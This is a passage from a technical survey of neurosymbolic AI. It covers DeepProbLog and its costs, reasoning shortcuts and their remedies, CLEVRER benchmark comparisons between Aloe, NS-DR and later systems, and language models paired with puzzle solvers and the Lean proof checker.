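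The sums contain enough information to identify every digit. Only 0 + 0 gives 0, which identifies the zeros. If an image paired with a known 0 has a sum of 1, that image must be a 1, and the same argument works for the other digits. Gradient descent doesn't identify the digits in this order, but the same information is available during training.

The extended paper *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary convolutional network that had to predict the sum directly.

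| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Two one-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| Two one-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

When a digit network trained on one-digit sums was connected to the program for two-digit numbers, it got 93.4% of those sums right without further training. The comparison with the ordinary network is uneven, though, because DeepProbLog started with the rule of addition and the ordinary network had to learn it. The gap between them therefore measures how many training examples a correct rule replaces.

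A programmer can also leave a gap in the program for a network to fill. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program that goes through a list comparing neighbours, but let a network decide whether to swap them. After training on lists of only two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 perfectly. This was possible because the program supplied the loop, and the network only had to learn which of two numbers is larger.

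### Why exact inference becomes expensive

To find the exact probability of an answer, the system has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that lead to it. The number of possible digit combinations grows from 100 for two one-digit numbers to 100 million for two four-digit numbers. The general problem, called weighted model counting, is "#P-hard", which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

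DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the relevant rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Suppose Mary calls if she hears the alarm, and either a burglary or an earthquake sets it off. The probabilities are 0.5 for hearing it, 0.1 for a burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake. Mary could call after a burglary alone (0.04), an earthquake alone (0.09) or both (0.01), for a total probability of 0.14. A circuit can get the same result without listing these combinations by computing 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). This removes only a little calculation here but can remove an enormous amount in larger problems.

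Building the circuit also takes time. For one-digit addition, finding the relevant rules and compiling them took 0.01 seconds per example, five times as long as running the network and the circuit. For a simplified poker game, building the circuit took 1.3 seconds, while running the network and the circuit took 0.05. Manhaeve and colleagues therefore store the circuits and reuse them. One-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

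Writing the problem differently can save far more. People add long numbers one column at a time, and each column has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, counting the two possible carries, so adding two four-digit numbers involves 800 cases instead of 100 million. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that benefits from this kind of structure. The system assigns probabilities to the steps of a proof, solves each subproblem once and reuses the result. When a problem has too many subproblems for this, the system can learn from a sample of proofs instead.

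They compared it with other systems on adding two long numbers and stopped any training run after 24 hours. Each cell shows the share of sums that were entirely correct and the training time in minutes.

| System | 4 digits each | 15 digits each | 100 digits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStochLog (exact) | 92.7%, 141 | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog (exact) | 93.5%, 880 | 77.1%, 1,325 | timed out |
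| A-NeSI (approximate) | 92.6%, 70 | 75.9%, 917 | timed out |
| EXAL (approximate) | 91.8%, 32 | 73.3%, 145 | timed out |
| DeepProofLog (exact) | 94.0%, 25 | 80.8%, 42 | 37.8%, 106 |
| DeepProofLog (sampled) | 93.5%, 26 | 76.9%, 50 | 0.0%, 283 |

Accuracy falls with length because one misread digit usually makes the whole sum wrong. A network that reads 99.07% of digits correctly would read all 200 digits of two 100-digit numbers correctly only 15% of the time. Exact rules can't correct these errors. The failure of the sampled version at 100 digits also suggests that the exact version succeeds because addition has a convenient structure, which many problems lack.

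The sampled version did better at finding missing facts in databases, such as who is whose uncle. On a set of family relations, it needed 12,334 rule evaluations, while a rival method at its deepest setting generated 181,095. But all the logic-based systems in this test started from the scores of a purely neural model, RotatE, and adjusted them. DeepProofLog gave a readable proof for each answer, but on a larger database of word meanings its ranking score was 0.834, barely above RotatE's 0.833.

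### Logic as a training penalty

Some designs use logic mainly to shape the network during training. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, compare several of them using the rule that a self-driving car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

With a "semantic loss", the network outputs both the concepts and the decision. Suppose the correct decision for an image is "stop", and the network gives a probability of 0.3 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The probability that at least one is present, as the rule requires, is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. In general,

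semantic loss = −ln Σ p(c | x),

where x is the image and the sum covers every combination of concepts c that fits the correct answer under the rules. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a chosen constant, to the usual error on the answer.

After training, engineers can remove the logic and use the network alone. This saves time and memory, though training still requires the computationally demanding sum. The network alone may, however, output both "red light" and "go" for an unfamiliar image. DeepProbLog prevents this by computing the decision from the concepts.

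Logic Tensor Networks avoid the sum over combinations by using fuzzy logic, and train the network to make the rules as true as possible. In the usual version, "a or b" has the value a + b − ab, which also gives 0.44 for the red light and the pedestrian. The two methods differ when a formula includes the same concept twice. "There is a red light or there isn't" always has a probability of 1, but with a value of 0.3 for "red light", its fuzzy value is 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.79. Two logically equivalent versions of a rule can therefore train the network differently. After training, a Logic Tensor Network picks the most probable concepts and then the answer that best fits the rules. Marconato and colleagues note that its answers can still break the rules.

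### Right answers from wrong symbols

In all these designs, the network's symbols may not mean what their names suggest. A system takes a reasoning shortcut when it applies correct rules to wrong concepts and still gives correct answers. For example, a network that sees images of two binary digits and learns only from their XOR could mistake every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0.

| Digits in the images | Correct XOR | Digits the network reports | XOR of the reported digits |
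|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth columns agree in every row, so the loss is as low as it would be with the right digits. More examples of the same kind won't correct the mistake. It appears only when someone reuses the network with another rule, such as AND, which would give the wrong answer for two 0s and for two 1s.

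Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts for this XOR task. If the network processes both images together, it could output any pair of digits for each of the four possible input pairs. Two of the four possible outputs give the right XOR for each input pair, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings give the right answer for every input. One is the intended mapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to process each image separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap the digits, labeling 0 as 1 and 1 as 0.

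Manhaeve and colleagues had already measured something similar in DeepProbLog. They showed two networks pictures of two coins and labelled each picture only "same" or "different". Each network was supposed to pick one coin and learn whether it showed heads or tails. Four solutions fit the labels equally well, because the networks can swap coins and can swap heads with tails. They trained the system 100 times at each setting, sometimes adding a few examples that also labelled one coin.

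| Examples with a coin labelled | Intended solution | Another solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without coin labels, a quarter of the successful runs found the intended solution, as expected if the system picked one of the four solutions at random.

A shortcut can also merge concepts. When Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network on sets of three images, where the third showed the sum of the first two, it soon labelled every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In four of ten runs of the poker game, the network either swapped queens and aces or labelled both queens and kings as kings. Some of these runs may be training failures rather than true shortcuts, since merging two ranks should change the odds of some hands.

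Under the driving rule, a network can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues cite earlier experiments on dashcam images in which this happened. They also describe a hypothetical ambulance that uses the same network with a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance might mistake pedestrians in the road for red lights and drive on.

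### When the rules determine the symbols

Marconato and colleagues identify four things that affect the number of shortcuts: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the other training objectives, and which mistakes the network can learn.

If c₁ and c₂ are yes-or-no concepts, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives a different answer for each of their four combinations, so the network must identify both concepts correctly to get the right answer. The rule y = c₁ OR c₂ gives the same answer for three of the combinations, so the network can mistake any of those three for another and still answer correctly.

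Digit addition shows the effect of the training data. If the only examples are 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, a network could misread the images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 identifies the 5, and the other sums then identify the 3, the 2 and the 4.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat such cases as puzzles and use a solver to search for alternative readings. One of their examples has the digits 0 to 3 and only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Even if each image must stand for a different digit, eight readings satisfy both sums. Fixing the meaning of the 1 leaves two readings, and fixing the 0 as well leaves one.

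They prove that checking a set of rules for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Checking that no two symbols can trade places isn't enough, because three or more might trade places in a cycle. Their program can add constraints until only the intended reading remains, but finding the smallest set of constraints to add is also hard.

The result of such a check depends on what it assumes about the network. A standard test uses the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If images of different digits must get different labels from 0 to 4, only the intended labeling fits. Without that assumption, the network could label images of both 2 and 4 as 3, and images of 3 as 2, and every sum would still be right. Takemura and colleagues' program can search with or without the assumption, and an engineer should probably run it without, since trained networks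 do merge concepts.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but learning from answers alone is appealing largely because it avoids that work. Marconato and colleagues review the alternatives.

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Can remove every shortcut | In the worst case, people must label every combination of concepts |
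| Label a few typical examples of each concept | Ties each concept to known cases | Works only if the concepts form separate clusters in the network |
| Add a second task with the same concepts | Removes shortcuts that fit only one task | Needs more answers and a well-chosen task |
| Process each object separately | Stops the network from mixing up objects | Something has to locate the objects first |
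| Rebuild the image from the concepts | Discourages merged concepts | Needs another network, and swaps can remain |
| Reward varied concept outputs | Discourages merged concepts cheaply | No guarantee that the concepts are right |
| Add rules | Can separate concepts that the old rules treat alike | Needs expertise, and some rules, such as addition, leave nothing to add |

A second task can remove much of the ambiguity but still leave some. If two digits have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, they must be 4 and 5, but this doesn't determine which image shows which digit.

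*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) develops the method that uses a few typical examples. The network assigns a concept to an image according to how close the image is to the average of that concept's labelled examples. The paper also reports that rebuilding the image and rewarding varied outputs work only in limited settings and fail on harder tests. In the results Marconato and colleagues collected, labelling concepts and using typical examples each prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and logic tasks, but neither prevented all of them on the dashcam images, where mistakes would be most dangerous.

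If some shortcuts can't be removed, a system can at least flag which of its concept predictions are uncertain. A method called BEARS trains several networks, usually five to ten, in a way that favors different shortcuts in each. If their predictions differ for pedestrians but match for green lights, the averaged prediction is uncertain only for pedestrians. A person can then label the uncertain cases first.

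Many systems can't represent this kind of uncertainty with a single network because, to save computation, they treat the concepts in an image as independent. In the XOR task, suppose the images show 1 and 0. To account for the swap, a network should give a probability of 0.5 to "1, 0" and 0.5 to "0, 1", since both lead to the right answer. With independent outputs, it can only give 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each for each image. Half of the probability then goes to "0, 0" and "1, 1", which lead to the wrong answer.

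### What people can read and check

The rules in these systems are easy to inspect. An engineer can read the two-line addition program, correct it, or use it for longer numbers, which is much harder with 257 neurons in Llama. But the perception network is as hard to interpret as any other neural network, and the names of its outputs don't affect what they respond to.

Mistaken symbols limit both explanations and proofs. A driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights will give a red light as its reason for stopping when it stopped for a pedestrian. A proof that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true protects real pedestrians only if the network sets that symbol to true when they appear. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept limits leakage in concept bottlenecks, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a shortcut can still produce the right decision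 from wrong values.

Systems that learn both their concepts and their rules can get both wrong. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never pairs an even first digit with an odd second one. Marconato and colleagues show that a network could label even digits 0 and odd digits 1, and learn the rule "subtract the second from the first". This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 when the first digit is even and the second is odd.

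Researchers rarely test whether people understand these systems' explanations. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies, published from 2017 to mid-2025, that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. About 45% describe hybrid systems, and that share has grown since 2020. Few of the studies involved human subjects, and evaluation methods varied widely. Symbolic rules look more readable than weights, and surely are for short programs, but there is little direct evidence of how much they help their intended users.

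### The case against purely neural models

Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that purely neural models struggle with structured reasoning, need too much data, can't easily take in expert knowledge, are hard to explain, may violate constraints that have to hold, and do badly when conditions differ from those in training.

The digit experiments support the points about data and expert knowledge, at least when the rule is known and simple. The point about structured reasoning is weaker now that language models solve research problems in mathematics. Belle and Marcus would probably reply that many of these models use code interpreters or other symbolic tools, which they count as neurosymbolic. But they define the field so broadly that they also consider AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, to be in its spirit because its design includes geometric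 constraints. This makes it hard to say what would count as a success for purely neural networks.

Belle and Marcus's argument about constraints is stronger for systems that apply the rules each time they run, as DeepProbLog does, than for those that use them only in training, through a semantic loss. Even in the first kind, the rules constrain only how the answer follows from the symbols, and the network that supplies the symbols may misread unfamiliar handwriting or street scenes like any other network. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a trained network may not follow the rules in its loss function, or may learn something its designers didn't intend. They consider neurosymbolic methods probably necessary for progress in AI, but not sufficient.

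## How the approaches compare on the same tasks

Researchers have rarely tested concept-specific neurons and neurosymbolic systems on the same task, and nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of an essence neural network (ENN) with a neurosymbolic system. In 2021 VentureBeat mentioned ENNs alongside two systems that had been compared on the CLEVRER benchmark, but it reported no ENN score. ENNs and DeepProbLog have both been tested on MNIST digits, but their accuracies aren't comparable because the ENN learned from a label for each digit and DeepProbLog learned from the sums of digits.

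The Deep Concept Reasoner, which developed from the concept bottleneck, did about as well as four neurosymbolic systems at adding digits. Carrow and colleagues tested their logic neurons and a logic gate network on the same data tables. Reading the neurons of an ordinary network can't be compared in this way, because it is a method for studying a network and doesn't produce answers to the tasks.

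The fullest record of a direct contest is on CLEVRER, where systems with an explicit program have competed with networks that have none.

### Videos of colliding objects

In *CLEVRER* (2019), Yi, Gan and colleagues published 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding across a tabletop and hitting one another. A physics engine generated the motion, so an exact record exists of every path and collision. The videos come with about 305,000 questions of four types:

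- Descriptive questions ask about what the video shows, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends.
- Explanatory questions ask which objects or events were responsible for a collision.
- Predictive questions ask what will happen after the video ends.
- Counterfactual questions ask what would happen under a changed condition, such as the removal of one object.

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The others are multiple choice, and a model gets credit only if it judges every option correctly.

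Yi and colleagues, who worked at MIT, Harvard and other institutions, built a neurosymbolic system called NS-DR. It has four parts:

1. A vision network finds the objects in each frame and identifies their shape, colour and material.
2. A second network learns how the objects move and predicts paths and collisions that the video doesn't show.
3. A language network translates the question into a short program.
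4. A program executor, written in ordinary Python, runs that program on the objects and events.

For the question about metal objects, the program lists all the objects, keeps the metal ones, keeps the ones of those moving at the end, and counts them. For an explanatory question, it works backwards through the collisions. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the first collision is one of the causes of the second.

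DeepMind's later network, Aloe, has no such program, and nobody assigned a concept to any of its neurons or wrote a rule about collisions. Ding, Hill and colleagues described it in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020). One network, trained without labels, divides each frame into at most eight objects and describes each with 16 numbers, which gives up to 200 object descriptions over 25 frames. A transformer takes these together with the words of the question, and its attention units can compare any object in any frame with any other object or word. Aloe learned from the correct answers and from a second task, filling in objects hidden from it.

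The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. MAC (V+) was the strongest of the earlier networks on counterfactual questions.

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+), no logic program | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR, with a logic program | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| Aloe, no logic program | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

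By 2020, these results no longer looked like good evidence that causal questions need explicit logic, although they had in 2019. Aloe also needed less supervision than NS-DR, which learned from 4,000 frames with labelled objects and 1,000 questions paired with programs.

Aloe does have some built-in structure, because it divides the scene into objects. When Ding and colleagues replaced those objects with features from a grid of image regions, its counterfactual score fell to 32.4%, below NS-DR's. The division into objects seems to have mattered a great deal, even though Aloe learned to reason about them through training.

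### Why counterfactual questions separated the two

Aloe led NS-DR by 6 points on descriptive questions and by 33 on counterfactual ones. NS-DR's counterfactual errors probably came from its predictions rather than the logic in its executor. To decide whether two objects would collide if a third were missing, the executor only looks for that collision in a list of events predicted by the second network, whose errors grow with time. If the network gets an object's direction wrong by two degrees, the object will be off course by about a third of its own width after travelling ten widths, which can turn a glancing collision into a miss. Yi and colleagues themselves blamed poor long-term prediction.

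Many of these predictions were unnecessary. Ding and colleagues found that about 47% of the counterfactual questions remove an object that never hit anything, so the video already shows what would happen. NS-DR still simulated the scene from the beginning and could get even these questions wrong.

In *Think before You Simulate*, Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2025) fixed this with more logic. Their program works out which objects the removed object could have affected, and from what moment. In one of their examples, a blue object hits a green one at frame 55, and a purple object and a cyan one collide at frame 100. Without the blue object, the green one would move differently after frame 55, so the system has to simulate it from there. The cyan object touched the green one only at frame 30, before the blue and green objects collided. Based on the recorded collisions, then, the blue object couldn't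 have affected the purple and cyan ones, so the system can take their collision from the video.

A simplified version of this method overrode NS-DR's prediction whenever the removed object was one of the two objects in question or had no recorded influence on them. Accuracy on those options rose from 75.3% to 95.1%. NS-DR's score on whole counterfactual questions rose from 42.2% to 78.3%, slightly above Aloe's, without a better simulator. The original gap is therefore weak evidence about whether explicit logic can handle counterfactuals, because NS-DR had applied its logic only after the simulation introduced the errors.

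The easy questions also inflate Aloe's score of 75.6%. Ding and colleagues tested it on the harder ones, where the removed object did hit something and the events in the video don't simply give the answer. Aloe scored 59.8%, well above chance, so it had learned something about altered outcomes, but less than the higher score suggests.

Rovai (2026), in *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning*, tests rules without errors of vision by giving a program exact records of the videos. The program answered 99.9% of explanatory questions correctly but only 59.9% of counterfactual ones. Its main rule is that removing an object would prevent any collision that has the object in its causal history. This rule can't identify most new collisions, because they depend on where the objects would have gone. The program predicts that two objects will collide if both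 had hit the removed one. Rules about events also need a good model of motion, whether hand-written or learned by a network.

Aloe also beat a neurosymbolic system, NS-OPT, on ACRE, a test of inferring causes. Each problem shows six scenes of objects on a machine that lights up if at least one object is a "Blicket". The model has to say whether a new set of objects would light up the machine, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. When the test problems had a different number of lit scenes from those in training, Aloe scored 93.9% and NS-OPT 67.4%. Most of the gap came from cases where another object could explain the light, on which Aloe scored 94.5% and NS-OPT 16.1%. But NS-OPT did better, 88.4% to 71.2%, when the answer required combining evidence from several scenes. That part of the test is the closest to chaining steps, so NS-OPT has a strength that the overall score doesn't show.

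### CLEVRER since 2020

Neurosymbolic systems soon regained the lead on counterfactual questions by improving their physics models. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced VRDP, which fits a small physics engine to each video. VRDP adjusts each object's mass, bounciness and starting speed until the simulated paths match the observed ones. It can then remove an object, run the engine again and pass the result to a program executor.

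Recent general-purpose models can attempt the questions without training on CLEVRER. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) report tests of several such models. They also test their own systems, in which a general model uses software tools to rebuild the scene as a simulation and experiment on it.

| System | Method | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
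|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRDP | Fitted physics and a program | 91.9 | 91.4 | 84.3 |
| ODDN-Aloe | Improved Aloe, no program | 97.0 | 91.8 | 80.1 |
| VRDP as improved by Ishay and colleagues | Logic decides when to simulate | 98.8 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model, eight frames | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| PhysMind | General model builds a simulation | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Asking the World | General model builds and revises a simulation | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

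The first three rows are results on the full test set and the others are on 1,000 validation videos, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Part of the improved VRDP's score also comes from smoother object tracking and a new physics simulator.

The clearest comparison is between two uses of Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 16.6% on counterfactual questions when it answered directly from the video, and 75.2% as the basis of Asking the World, which let it delete an object and simulate the scene. Simulation doesn't always help, though. PhysMind did much worse than GPT-5.5 on predictive questions, presumably because its reconstructed scenes weren't accurate enough.

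A person can inspect a simulation or a program and see why it gave an answer. A language model's written reasoning looks similar but is weaker evidence of why the model gave its answer. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small video models to cite a region of the video for each step of their reasoning, then blacked out the cited regions. On CLEVRER, this changed 9.7% of correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 4.5% when they blacked out random regions of the same size. On videos of everyday life, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, although the citations usually pointed to the right objects. Answers about the everyday videos hardly depended on the cited regions, perhaps because the same objects were visible in many other frames.

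The explanations also came with lower accuracy. In one comparison, a model that wrote out its reasoning judged 73.9% of CLEVRER options correctly, while one trained on the same questions to give only the answer judged 90.6% correctly.

### Language models and puzzle solvers

In a zebra puzzle, a list of clues determines who lives in which house, with which pet, and so on. A puzzle with six houses and six properties has (6!)⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, possible arrangements. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) compares language models working alone with three methods in which the model only translates the clues and a solver finds the arrangement.

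Their own method checks whether the translated clues leave exactly one solution. Suppose a cat, a horse and a dog live in three houses in a row. The cat is directly to the left of the horse, and the dog isn't in house 3. The only solution is dog, cat, horse. If the model translates "directly to the left" as "somewhere to the left", then cat, dog, horse also fits. The solver finds more than one solution, so the model has to revise its translation.

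The check misses some errors. If the model translates "left" as "right", the clues still have a single solution: dog, horse, cat. The solver's reasoning is correct, but the answer is wrong. The same problem arises when a perception network supplies the wrong symbols to a correct program.

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 puzzles solved with three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Logic-LM and Logic.py are earlier ways of connecting a language model to a solver.

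| Version of the model | Alone | Logic-LM | Logic.py | New method, no feedback | New method, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.7 | 25.6 | 68.0 | 82.6 | 84.9 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 66.1 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| Trained to reason at length | 27.5 | – | 45.1 | 3.3 | 10.3 |

The advantage of using a solver is clearest in the base model's results. On the smallest puzzles, the model solved 98% alone and 97% with the solver. On the largest, it solved none alone and 52% with the solver.

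Skaisgiris and colleagues say in their abstract that their approach consistently beats plain language models, but the other two rows don't support this. The version trained to reason at length probably did badly because each call allowed only 4,096 output tokens, which the model could use up before it finished translating. Logic.py could make several calls, so its total allowance was larger. The result depends as much on how well a particular model writes the solver's input as on the solver.

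He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that the type of problem also matters. Given one worked example, GPT-4o solved 71.7% of the same set of zebra puzzles by writing Python for a solver and 28.2% by reasoning in words. On EntailmentBank, where a model has to build an argument from ordinary facts, switching from words to the logic language Prolog lowered its score from 81.8% to 27.4%.

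A zebra puzzle includes every fact the solver needs, but most everyday arguments leave some out. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses the question "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" A solver can't answer it until the language model supplies the missing facts, such as when each man lived. Neither puzzle study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may gain less from a solver on puzzles of this size.

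### Language models and proof checkers

A solver finds the answer itself, whereas a proof checker uses explicit logic only to test an argument that the language model has found. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or results it has already accepted.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers a = 2m and b = 2n is even, a model has to give a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. It might propose k = m + n, and Lean can confirm that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If the model proposed k = m × n, the proof would fail. Because m and n are variables, a successful proof covers every pair of even numbers.

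The proof is equally good whether the model came up with m + n using neurons with clear meanings, distributed patterns or a lucky guess. Belle and Marcus count such combinations as neurosymbolic, citing AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model guides a search for proofs in Lean.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Outsiders can't examine the neurons of an unreleased model, but they can run this code. Someone has to check the other papers by reading them.

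People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgot this could write a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But mathematicians can check for this by reading the definitions, which is much easier than finding out what "pedestrian" represents in a vision network. Most things in a photograph have no comparable definition in terms of pixels, so a proof checker can't certify that a picture shows a raven.

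### The five approaches side by side

The tasks in the table's last column are too different for ranking the approaches, but they indicate roughly the scale at which each has worked.

| Approach | Who supplies the concepts | Where the rules are | Variables | What people can inspect | A large demonstrated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essence neural networks | People label classes; clustering finds subconcepts | In the neurons' weights | Only in code distilled from the network | The groups each neuron separates; sometimes short code | Reading MNIST digits |
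| Logic-gate neurons | People name the inputs; learned gates often have no names | In the gates and their connections | In IBM's design, through tables of instances | Every gate; whole formulas only in small networks | Classifying small colour photographs with under 29 million gates |
| Concept bottlenecks | People, or a language model that suggests a list | In the part that turns concepts into an answer | No | Predicted concepts, which may carry extra information | Grading arthritis in a set of 36,369 knee x-rays |
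| Ordinary networks read by neuron | Training; people or AI models add labels later | Spread over neurons and attention units | Partly, in patterns over many units | Neuron labels and partial circuits | Tracing two-step questions about state capitals in an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Perception plus logic | People name the symbols; a network learns to recognize them | In an explicit program | Yes | The program and its symbols, but not how the network perceives | Answering questions about CLEVRER's videos |
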